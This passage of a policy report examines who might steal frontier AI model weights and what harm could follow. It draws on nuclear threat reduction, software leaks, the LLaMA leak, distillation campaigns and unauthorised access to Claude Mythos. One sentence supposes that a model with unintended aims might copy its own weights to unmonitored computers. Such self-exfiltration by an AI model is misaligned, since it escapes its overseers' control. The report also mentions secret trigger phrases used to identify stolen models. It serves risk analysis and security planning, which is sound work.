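Seized material provides some indirect evidence about thefts. If smugglers are still selling uranium stolen in the 1990s, as the Moldovan case suggested, there have probably been few new thefts. This modestly supports the view that security improved, but it doesn't show whether a terrorist group would have known what to do with the uranium.

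Failed purchases would help more with that question. If a skilled group searched hard and found no genuine material, that would be evidence that the locks mattered. The known attempts mostly involve buyers who fell for swindlers or didn't know what they were looking for, which fits the sceptics' view better. But if the stores were secure, only swindlers would be left in the market, so even these cases are ambiguous.

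American support stopped in 2014 and equipment has aged since then, but there has been no known wave of thefts. Russia may have maintained the upgrades well enough on its own, or there may never have been much demand for the material. Thefts may also have happened without anyone outside Russia knowing.

On this evidence, the programme deserves a good deal of credit for the Soviet Union having one nuclear-armed successor instead of four. It probably also reduced theft of nuclear material. We don't know how much it reduced the risk of nuclear terrorism, because that depends on how many capable groups would have sought the material.

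The programme may still have been worth the money. If one attack would cost $4 trillion, as Bunn assumed, spending $1.65 billion a year breaks even when it lowers the chance of an attack by about 0.4 percentage points a decade. That is easy to believe if the risk was 20 percent a decade, but if it was 1 percent, the spending would have had to remove two-fifths of it. Preventing terrorism was also never the programme's only purpose. It destroyed hundreds of missiles that could have reached the United States, and it spent much of its money on reducing chemical and biological dangers.

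### What the programme depended on

Threat reduction worked best on objects that were scarce and easy to count. It is easy to confirm that a missile silo has been destroyed, and counting the warheads in a store shows whether any are missing. Fissile material is harder to track because it comes as powder, metal and fuel, but it can still be weighed, and a country that gives up all of it can't easily make more.

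The biological work had neither advantage, because dangerous germs occur in nature, multiply, and are easy to carry. The programme could secure a laboratory, but it could never rid a country of a disease as it had removed the last uranium. It moved towards training and disease surveillance, and Congress began asking how anyone could tell whether these reduced the threat. In a 2012 review, the National Academy of Sciences agreed that this was hard to measure and advised the agencies to define their goals first.

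The programme also had to find weapons and germ collections before it could secure them. Russia could list the military stores that held Soviet warheads, though it was sometimes slow to share the list. Germ collections were harder to locate. The United States learned only gradually about samples held at a network of anti-plague institutes across 11 former Soviet republics, and some of the new governments didn't know that the Soviet military had left biological facilities on their territory.

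Cooperative threat reduction depended above all on the holder's consent. Kazakhstan and Ukraine consented in return for money, help and better relations with the United States. Russia consented for some sites but not others, and later withdrew its consent. During Syria's civil war, the United States feared that terrorists would capture the government's chemical weapons, but American officials judged that securing them by force would be extremely difficult and probably require ground troops. They helped Syria's neighbours watch their borders instead. The weapons left the country for destruction only after the Syrian government agreed, in September 2013, to give them up.

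## What has happened when software was stolen?

Cooperative threat reduction dealt with objects that governments could count and remove, but nobody can remove every copy of a stolen file. The damage therefore depends on what the new holders can do with it and how well everyone else can protect themselves. Most software thefts have hurt only the owner, if anyone, but a few have led to shutdowns at hospitals and ports.

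### Company source code

Source code is the text that programmers write and a computer turns into a finished program. When someone steals it from a company, the usual fear is that attackers will find flaws in it and use them against customers.

In February 2004, parts of the source code for Microsoft's Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 appeared online. Within days, someone published a flaw in an old version of Microsoft's browser, apparently found by reading the code. In September 2020, code for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 also appeared online, and hobbyists built working systems from it. Nobody has publicly traced a large malware outbreak to either leak, although the second looked more dangerous because many old machines still ran XP and Microsoft had stopped supporting it.

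One reason is that attackers didn't need the source code. They could look for flaws in the finished program, and anyone can buy a copy of Windows. After intruders viewed some of Microsoft's source code in 2020, the company said it already assumed in its threat models that attackers knew the code. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a frontier model that runs only on its developer's servers, because outsiders have no copy until someone steals one.

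In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ stole data from the chip designer Nvidia, claiming to have taken about a terabyte. The group demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards and publish its driver code. It then released employees' login details and the code of a prized image-sharpening program. Nvidia still became the most valuable company in the world in June 2024, despite fears that rivals would copy its technology. The clearest harm to outsiders came from two old digital certificates in the stolen data. Software companies use such certificates to prove that a program is theirs, and within days criminals were using these two to pass off malicious programs as Nvidia's.

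Stolen source code can still badly hurt its owner if the thief is a competitor or a large customer. American Superconductor wrote the control software for wind turbines made by the Chinese company Sinovel. In 2011, an American Superconductor engineer secretly supplied Sinovel with the code, so Sinovel no longer needed to buy it. US prosecutors said that American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. If stolen weights are like ordinary stolen software, their theft would likewise harm the developer, perhaps severely, without endangering the public.

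### A security tool that criminals adopted

Security specialists use a product called Cobalt Strike to imitate an intruder inside a client's network, so that the client can fix weaknesses before a real intruder exploits them. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals got around this by removing the licence controls from older versions and trading the cracked copies.

At first, most people who misused Cobalt Strike were already skilled. TechRepublic's *How legitimate security tool Cobalt Strike is being used in cyberattacks* reports that the security firm Proofpoint attributed about 66 percent of the Cobalt Strike campaigns it saw from 2016 to 2018 to well-funded criminals and spies. From 2019 to 2021, their share fell to 15 percent because ordinary criminals had taken up the tool. Britain's National Crime Agency explains that the legal product comes with training guides and videos, so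 people using it illegally needed little skill or money.

Many used it to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware families that relied on cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The attacks delayed some patients' chemotherapy. Microsoft says the intruders who attacked Ireland's health service in 2021 took over more than 80 percent of its computer system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Hackers working for the governments of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies.

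Some of this harm would have happened without the piracy, since ransomware gangs that lacked Cobalt Strike would presumably have used another tool. The campaign against the cracked copies gives some idea of how easily the gangs could switch.

On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a security group for the health sector to disrupt the servers from which criminals ran the cracked copies. In the last week of June 2024, police in several countries, led by the National Crime Agency, acted against 690 instances at 129 internet providers, and 593 of them were offline by the end of the week. Fortra reported in March 2025 that unauthorised copies had fallen by 80 percent in two years, and that the average takedown worldwide took less than two weeks.

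Fortra has an interest in good news about its own product, and other trackers saw a slower decline. Recorded Future (2025) found that Cobalt Strike still accounted for two-thirds of the control servers for tools of this kind in 2024. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* put the share at about half in 2025, although the company had also started detecting more rival tools. The big fall came later, from 3,451 Cobalt Strike control servers in the second half of 2025 to 1,110 in the first half of 2026, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026).

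Over the same months, detections of Sliver, a free open-source alternative, rose from 1,904 to 3,008. Detections of the two tools combined fell by 23 percent, while control servers for all malicious software fell by 30 percent. So the criminals who gave up Cobalt Strike may have switched tools. Spamhaus doesn't know whether the takedowns, the criminals' preferences or both explain the change.

Cobalt Strike, like an AI model, has many legitimate uses, and no patch would make stolen copies of either harmless. But police could find the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike because infected machines have to contact a control server over the internet. Someone who runs a stolen model on their own chips doesn't have to expose it to anyone.

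### The hacking tools of the National Security Agency

The strongest case for treating stolen software as a serious matter involves hacking tools built by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications. The tools could break into Windows computers through flaws that Microsoft didn't know about. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of them, and nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got them.

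| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | A spy group is already using versions of some of the tools |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish samples and offer the rest to the highest bidder |
| January 2017 | They announce an auction of dozens of tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch for supported versions of Windows |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish a large final batch for anyone to download |
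| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads around the world, and Microsoft patches older versions of Windows |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine |

Microsoft probably released the March patch only because the NSA noticed the theft. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* cites a Washington Post account in which unnamed sources said the agency warned Microsoft after learning what had been stolen. When the tools became public a month after the patch, the danger seemed to have passed. The next day, Hackett (2017) called the release a "dud" in *Data Sheet*, a Fortune newsletter.

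Four weeks after publication, someone used one of the tools to spread the WannaCry ransomware. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS), according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It also infected another 603 health organisations, mostly family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. On the first evening, a security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" that stopped the program from locking more computers. Researchers at Imperial College London later compared hospital records and found no rise in deaths at the infected trusts.

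### Why the patch didn't prevent the harm

A patch protects a machine only if someone installs it. The NHS had 59 days between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry, and its digital agency sent critical alerts in March and April. But the agency couldn't order a hospital to act, and the health department had no formal way to check who had complied. Before the attack, the agency had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

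The National Audit Office found that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available, and that better-managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched ones. Microsoft had no general patch for the older Windows XP until the day of the attack, when it issued one for systems it no longer supported (KNAU, 2017). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded that weekend in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that updating can be a "formidable practical challenge" for large organisations. They have to test each update, and may have to interrupt work to install it.

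WannaCry was a clear warning, but many organisations didn't act on it. Columbia SIPA (2022), a case study from Columbia University, says that millions of systems were still unpatched when NotPetya struck six weeks later. NotPetya was also harder to stop because its makers had combined the NSA's exploit with another tool, which let it spread to machines that did have the patch. A company could therefore patch almost all its computers and still lose most of them.

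NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It entered through Ukrainian accounting software and spread to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* reports that a Pennsylvania hospital group lost computer systems used in cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week.

### Who used the tools, and what it cost

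The White House blamed governments for the two worst attacks that used the published tools. It attributed WannaCry to North Korea (Fortune, *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’*, 2017) and NotPetya to Russia's military (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). Many other attackers also rushed to use the tools. But the most destructive users already had trained staff, and the leak gave them a better way to spread their malware. Organisational capability therefore still mattered after anyone could download the tools.

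A spy group that security companies call Buckeye used the same kind of tools, but probably to gather information. Its known targets were a handful of organisations in places such as Hong Kong, Belgium and Vietnam. Symantec's *Buckeye* found that the group was using versions of the tools by 31 March 2016, more than a year before the final batch became public. CBS News, which describes the hackers as linked to China, quotes a Symantec director who was surprised that they had used the tools for two years "without anyone noticing".

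Symantec thinks the group Buckeye may have rebuilt the NSA's tools from traces of an attack it observed, rather than stealing them. Distillation similarly copies some of a model's ability from its answers. Someone was still using Buckeye's version in September 2018, long after the group had apparently disappeared, so Buckeye may have passed the tools on.

The usual estimates of the damage are $4 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya, but neither is reliable. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) traces the first to the risk-modelling firm Cyence and the second to the White House. Researchers at RAND gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion for NotPetya, which Johansmeyer rejects as too extreme. Another published figure, $8 billion, started as an offhand remark Johansmeyer made at an insurance workshop.

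Company accounts give a firmer minimum. A list on the magazine site Zinio puts losses at $870 million for the drug maker Merck, $400 million for FedEx, $384 million for the building-materials company Saint-Gobain, $300 million for the shipping line Maersk, $188 million for the snack maker Mondelēz and $129 million for the consumer-goods company Reckitt Benckiser. These six losses total almost $2.3 billion. In late 2017, the Council on Foreign Relations had cited only $1.2 billion for all companies that had reported losses, so the reported total was still growing.

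In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found that disruption to the direct victims' customers amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Applying that ratio to the six companies gives roughly $9 billion, which makes the White House figure plausible, although losses aren't quite the same as a fall in profits.

Smith compared the theft to "the U.S. military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". The comparison is accurate in that the U.S. government had made the tools and failed to guard them. But a thief can fire a missile only once, while thousands of people could use copies of the NSA's tools at the same time. Unlike a missile's targets, though, vulnerable computers can be patched, and WGBH (2017) reports that Smith also recommended installing updates.

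Attacks using stolen software have done far less damage than a nuclear attack would. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost $14 billion, about a third of one percent of the $4 trillion that Bunn assumed for one terrorist nuclear bomb. Johansmeyer's estimates for all 24 major cyber incidents since 1998 total less than $400 billion in 2025 dollars, and most of those incidents involved no stolen tools. These figures leave out most of the harm to people, which was also far smaller than a nuclear bomb would cause.

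### Model weights that leaked

Three early leaks of model weights are publicly documented. All three models were far weaker than those of 2026, so the leaks are better evidence about how weights spread than about what a dangerous model would do.

In October 2022, intruders broke into NovelAI, a company that sold subscriptions for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures, and its image model was soon available online. NovelAI had built the model by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. Hobbyists ran the stolen copy at home and blended it with other models, and the resulting models circulated for years. Many hobbyists used the stolen model for sexual images, which the paid service also allowed. NovelAI no longer had exclusive use of the model, but it stayed in business and released better models.

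In March 2023, someone leaked Meta's LLaMA, a family of text models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on the message board 4chan. Meta had announced the models about a week earlier and offered them to researchers who applied for access. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published free software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University turned the same version into a chat assistant for less than $600 by training it on answers from an OpenAI model. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies remained easy to find.

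Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta that June to warn of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. The visible uses were mostly tinkering, as people built assistants, research tools and chatbots for sexual role play. Nobody has publicly traced a major attack to the leaked files. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, which left little reason to want the leaked one. By the time Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work, Meta had been giving such models away for over a year.

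The absence of traced harm is weaker evidence here than it was for the NSA's tools, because investigators could recognise those tools on an infected computer, but a fraudulent email rarely shows which model wrote it. Still, criminals had other models to use. WormGPT, a chatbot sold on criminal forums in 2023, was reportedly based on GPT-J, which anyone had been able to download since 2021.

The third leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that it behaved like a paid model from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was an early Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer. He didn't demand its removal but suggested that the uploader might credit the company. Hobbyists refined it and merged it with other models, as they had with NovelAI's.

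Only NovelAI's weights seem to have leaked through a break-in. The other two models leaked through people who had permission to use them, so protecting the developers' own servers could not have stopped those leaks.

### What made some thefts costly

The clearest difference is how much work a thief still had to do. Someone with the Windows source code had to find a flaw and write an attack before the code was useful, whereas Cobalt Strike worked straight away and came with manuals.

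| Theft | Ready to use? | Who could use it | Repair | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows source code | No | Anyone with the skill to find flaws | Patches, but rarely for XP | One flaw in an old browser |
| Turbine control code | Yes | One company | None | Over $1 billion, to the owner |
| Cobalt Strike | Yes | Ordinary criminals | Takedowns, server by server | Ransomware attacks, including on hospitals |
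| NSA tools in Buckeye's hands | Yes | A spy group | None until March 2017 | Espionage |
| NSA tools after publication | Yes | Anyone with hacking skills | A patch that many installed late | Perhaps $14 billion |
| LLaMA | After about a week | Anyone with a good computer | None | No major harm traced |

A ready-made tool also needs users who want it and can profit from it. Ransomware gangs already had victims, ways to collect payment and experience, so they could put a better tool to use immediately. There was no comparable trade in nuclear terrorism. A stolen model that helped with fraud or hacking would have an existing criminal market, but few people would have any use for one that helped with a mass-casualty attack.

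The NSA case comes close to a natural experiment on the effect of publication. For a year, a group called Buckeye used versions of the tools quietly against a few targets. Within eleven weeks of the final batch becoming public, there were two global outbreaks. Spies have good reason to use such tools sparingly, because heavy use would reveal them and lead to a patch. The comparison is imperfect, because Buckeye had only some of the tools and wanted information, while North Korea and Russia, which were behind the outbreaks, wanted money or destruction. Even so, it suggests that the public has less to fear from a state that steals weights and keeps them to itself than from a thief who posts them online.

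However, software held in secret may not stay secret. The NSA, one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies, lost control of its own tools. A government that steals model weights has to protect them from other thieves, and it may care less than the developer did about whether they spread further.

The NSA tools did more damage because patching was slow, but Microsoft could fix the flaw, and WannaCry couldn't infect patched machines. Nobody can patch a stolen model, so defenders can fix only the weaknesses it helps people exploit. That may be practical for software flaws and very hard for the weaknesses that fraud or biological attacks exploit.

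LLaMA is the exception in the table. It was public, cheap to run, impossible to recall and popular with thousands of capable users, yet it led to no known disaster. This is probably because it wasn't capable enough to help people do much harm that they couldn't already do with other models, including ChatGPT, which was better and free. If a far more capable model leaked in the same way, it would spread at least as fast, because the software for running leaked models already exists and many more people now know how to use it.

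## Who would steal frontier weights, and what would they do with them?

The leak of the NSA's hacking tools suggested that a theft endangers the public most when copies spread, so the danger from stolen weights depends largely on whether the thief keeps them or passes them on. The attackers most able to steal a frontier model generally have good reasons to keep it secret, and the people most eager to publish one seldom have the skill to break in, though those who work for the developer may not need to.

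### Five levels of attacker

RAND (2024) sorts attacks on AI developers into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5). The levels describe operations rather than attackers, so one government may run attacks at several levels. Sella Nevo, who led the work, gave rough sizes for each level in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

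| Level | Typical attacker | People | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, including teenagers with ready-made scripts | One, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | A skilled hacker, or a capable group making a low-priority attempt | One, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Large criminal groups, and insiders | Dozens in a criminal group | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading spy agencies on routine operations | Hundreds | Up to $10 million |
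| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | Perhaps thousands | Perhaps $1 billion |

Insiders share a level with criminal groups because many of the same defences work against both. An employee may know little about hacking but starts inside the outer defences. RAND also mentions terrorists at this level.

RAND lists 38 ways to get closer to a model's weights and judges that eight are probably feasible for states but not for less capable attackers. Its estimates assume the target has the security of an average technology company, so they are more useful for comparing attackers than for estimating the chance of theft from any particular developer.

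Experts know much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Nevo says there are tens of thousands of examples of attacks a year at the two lowest levels, and that capable companies can usually detect and stop them. Experts disagreed widely about the strongest attackers. Some told Nevo's team that standard good practice would stop even the best state operation, while others said no physically possible defence would. Nevo thinks the first view is clearly wrong, because states have broken into well-defended organisations, and that the second is overstated, because states have also failed to get secrets they wanted. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the top-level attacks they knew of had never become public.

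### What states and companies would want

Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, that a thief would make little money by selling public access to a stolen model. The developer has more chips and lower costs, so it could undercut the thief. If it had held the model back, it could release it to compete.

Banerjee also doubts that a rival would learn much from stolen weights about building the next model. The weights reveal the model's structure but not how the developer trained it. He makes an exception for a model trained on the company's internal documents, since a thief could ask it for trade secrets. One reader replied that current models probably don't contain information about how their developers trained them. In any case, Banerjee adds, an attacker who reached the weights has probably taken many of those secrets too.

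He thinks the best reason to steal a model is that it is unreleased and speeds up AI research. If a developer were using such a model internally to do research five times faster, a country that was behind in AI could steal it and do the same. This motive applies mainly to states and companies already in the AI race, because a thief would need researchers and chips to use the model this way.

*AI Security Priorities* warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage, and Nevo also speaks of years. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of free ones. By that estimate, stealing a released model would give the thief less than a year's lead over the free models. A theft could erase years of advantage only if the developer's unreleased models were much further ahead than its released ones, or if a short lead in AI research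 could grow into a long one.

A government might also want the model for its armed forces and spies. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance and weapons development. Just Security raises the concern that capabilities taken from American companies will reach the Chinese military through "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. A state with trained hackers and weapons scientists has the organisational capability that terrorists have lacked, so it could use a better model immediately.

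### What everyone else would want

Criminals would steal weights for money. A theft at RAND's third level costs up to $1 million, and Banerjee guesses that another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights. He doubts they would be worth that much, since free models are close behind and the buyer would face the same obstacles to making a profit. A criminal group could also use the model. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model could find unknown software flaws and, in many cases, turn them into working attacks, which ransomware gangs could use immediately. Criminals might also demand a ransom from the developer, as Lapsus$ did from Nvidia.

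Terrorists are more likely to get stolen weights from someone else than to steal them. A group that has struggled to recruit engineers would probably also struggle to recruit hackers good enough to break into a frontier developer, and no terrorist group is publicly known to have tried. Such a group could more realistically buy a copy or wait until someone publishes one. Free models would probably be good enough for propaganda and routine planning, so a stolen model would matter only for harder tasks.

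Some hackers want neither money nor power. Nevo says that amateurs surprisingly often attack for fun. Within a month of GPT-4's launch in 2023, someone used it to build ChaosGPT, a program told to try to destroy humanity. It didn't get far and may well have been a joke, but it shows how quickly somebody will try such a thing once a model is available. Other hackers might act on principle, because they think powerful AI should belong to everyone. Banerjee imagines such activists stealing a model to publish it.

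Insiders can have any of these motives, and someone may also bribe or blackmail them. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. Nevo gives the example of a company where 50 employees have full access to the weights. If the chief executive is 98 percent confident in each of them, the chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is about 36 percent (0.98^50), so a leak is more likely than not.

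That result depends heavily on Nevo's assumption of 98 percent. At 99.9 percent, the chance of a leak falls from 64 to 5 percent. No chief executive can tell those two levels of trustworthiness apart, but any of them can easily count the people who have access. With five people instead of 50, the chance of a leak is about 10 percent even at 98 percent trustworthiness.

eSecurity Planet's *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* covers the best-documented insider case in AI, in which an engineer took confidential files about Google's AI systems, but not model weights. He got past the company's controls with fairly unsophisticated techniques, according to SentinelOne's *Malicious Insider Threat to Strategic Enterprises*. Prosecutors said he was setting up an AI company in China at the time, so he had good reason to use the secrets himself rather than publish them.

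Banerjee's list ends with two possible thieves who don't fit well into RAND's levels. One is the activist, who is dangerous because of his aims rather than his budget. The other is the model itself, which might copy its own weights to unmonitored computers if it had aims its developer didn't intend. We can learn little about that case from the motives of human thieves.

### Keeping the weights or passing them on

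Once the weights leave the developer, the thief decides how many other people get them.

| Thief | Reasons to keep the weights | Reasons to pass them on |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | An advantage that others lack; secrecy about how it got in; fear of retaliation | Helping its own companies; money; weakening the leader |
| Rival company | A better product than its competitors; fear of lawsuits and sanctions | Pressure from its own government |
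| Criminal group | A tool that other gangs don't have | A sale; punishing a victim who won't pay |
| Terrorist group | Avoiding attention | Helping allies |
| Activist | Fear of prison | Publication is the purpose |

Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish a stolen model, because their diplomatic relations would suffer if the world knew they had taken it. The developer could recognise its own model in several ways. For example, it could train the model to respond unusually to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on the suspect copy. The developer would also tighten its security, and the state might not be able to steal another model. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with the sabotage of AI systems, similarly argues that a state caught attacking American companies faces diplomatic harm and possible retaliation.

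A hacking operation that began in 2019 is an example of this restraint. Nevo describes how hackers, probably working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a backdoor in an update from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers chose a little over 200 of them to spy on, controlled each intrusion by hand, and had about 14 months of access before anyone noticed. They could have caused chaos, but they kept quiet because they wanted information.

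Fear of retaliation, which Lieber and Press thought would stop any state from giving terrorists a nuclear bomb, would deter states less from sharing model weights. A secret phrase can identify a model's developer but not the thief. If a copy appeared anonymously, the suspects might include several governments, criminals and the developer's staff, whereas a terrorist nuclear bomb would have very few possible sources. The punishment would also be milder, since no government would destroy a country over leaked weights. And a state could share weights without losing its own copy, while giving away a bomb would shrink its arsenal.

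States probably keep stolen weights to themselves mainly to preserve an advantage. A government that published a stolen model would also be giving it to its enemies, domestic criminals and any rebels. This reason for secrecy weakens as free models catch up, but by then publication also does less harm.

Some states have less to lose. North Korea sold nuclear technology to Syria, and RAND cites estimates that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A country with no hope of leading in AI might even publish an American model to undercut the American lead. A state may also lose control of its copy, as the NSA did with its hacking tools.

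A state can also share much of a model's ability while keeping the weights secret. Its companies could train their own models on the stolen model's answers, without needing fake accounts to get them, and then publish those models as their own work. The secret phrase probably wouldn't carry over to the new models, so the developer would find it much harder to prove the theft. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, because a government can't use one bomb to make many slightly weaker ones.

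Criminals are harder to predict. Those who want to sell the weights have a reason to keep them secret, since nobody pays much for a file that is free online. But a buyer can't be sure that the seller has deleted every other copy, and can also resell the file. Extortion is worse for the public, because a gang that threatens to publish weights must sometimes do so for future victims to believe it. A developer that sensibly refuses to pay may therefore cause the release.

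An activist needs secrecy only to avoid arrest, and so is not at all like a state with a bomb. None of the known uranium smugglers wanted to give the material to everyone. The people who leaked LLaMA and Mistral's model are closer precedents. Nevo doesn't count those leaks as serious security failures, because both companies had shared the files fairly freely. But the leaks show that a person with access may publish a model without asking for anything in return.

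An insider who is unlikely to steal the weights but would probably publish them can therefore add as much to the risk of public release as a state that is more likely to steal them but would probably keep them secret. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a state steals a frontier model in the next five years, and a 5 percent chance that its copy then becomes public. The chance of public release by this route is 2 percent. If there is only a 2 percent chance that an insider steals the weights on principle, but a 90 percent chance that this insider then publishes them, the chance of release is 1.8 percent. A developer that mainly fears misuse by the public should therefore worry about its own staff as well as foreign spies, while one that mainly fears losing the lead in AI should worry mostly about the spies. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers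 have committed to securing their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

### What the distillation campaigns reveal

No state or company is publicly known to have stolen frontier weights, so the best evidence about what rivals want comes from distillation. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

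A larger campaign soon followed. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of having more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately comment, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The operators averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but each account averaged only about 26 a day, no more than a busy programmer might make. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that they concentrated on software engineering and agentic reasoning, which a model needs to carry out long tasks by itself.

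In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development and saved them a great deal of time and money. For example, they said Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They also said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

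Some details in the advisory are careless. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. Its list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so it is hard to call using it theft.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry considers distillation a common and neutral technique, says American companies have distilled Chinese models too, and would take countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a note by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that when the ministry answered similar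 accusations about Kimi K3 earlier, it flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone does it. The ministry is right that the technique is common, and the US agencies also call it legitimate in general, but that doesn't explain why anyone would need 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

If the accusations are broadly true, rival companies want the abilities of American frontier models badly enough to break rules on a huge scale. The abilities the agencies list are mostly commercial, such as coding, mathematics, legal work and customer service. This fits the software comparison, in which the thief is a competitor who wants a better product for less money. But the list doesn't rule out military use, since a government can use a good coding model for hacking.

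The campaigns are weaker evidence that the same companies would steal weights. Using fake accounts breaks a company's terms of use, but breaking into its servers is a serious crime that would probably bring a much stronger response. The companies may distil because they can't steal the weights, because they don't dare to, or because distillation is good enough. The campaigns also suggest that the companies didn't already have the weights. If Alibaba had had a copy of Claude in May 2026, it could have run the 28.8 million questions on its own machines. A Chinese intelligence agency might still have had a copy that it didn't share with the companies.

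These companies often give away the abilities they gain through distillation. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several of the others publish the weights of many of their models. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, notes that this strategy depends largely on future revenue and that China's AI industry isn't very profitable yet. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios complains that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. A company that stole a model's weights might therefore spread much of what it learned from them, even if it would never publish the weights themselves.

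So far the American response has been mild compared with the retaliation that deters nuclear transfers. By October, the US government had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and China had objected, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A government deciding whether to steal or share weights could reasonably conclude that the consequences of being caught are bearable.

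### The unauthorised use of Mythos

The other evidence about motives comes from a much smaller group, a handful of people in a private online forum. In April 2026, Anthropic offered a preview of Claude Mythos only to selected companies because it thought the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that the group got access on the day of the announcement.

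One member of the group did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and already had permission to use some of them. The group used details leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where Mythos was. They had an amateur's budget, but one member had some of an insider's access. Because they used the model on Anthropic's systems and did not obtain its weights, Anthropic could shut them out, and Cal-CSIC reports that it did.

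Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. The users reportedly avoided prompts about cybersecurity, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says they gave the model harmless tasks instead. They are the first known outsiders to reach a model with a reputation as a cyberweapon, and they apparently used it for fun, as most people did with LLaMA.

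This is weak evidence. The account of the group's motives comes from one anonymous person who knew about its activities and feared reprisal. The users also had a practical reason to avoid hacking prompts, because Anthropic might have noticed them. They would not have had that worry if they had been running the weights on their own computers.

Even if the account is accurate, it is a single case. If half of all such groups wanted to launch attacks, there would be an even chance that the first one discovered was harmless. Thirty harmless groups in a row would be much better evidence, but even that would happen about 4 percent of the time if one group in ten was malicious. And with a published model, a few malicious users could do serious harm.

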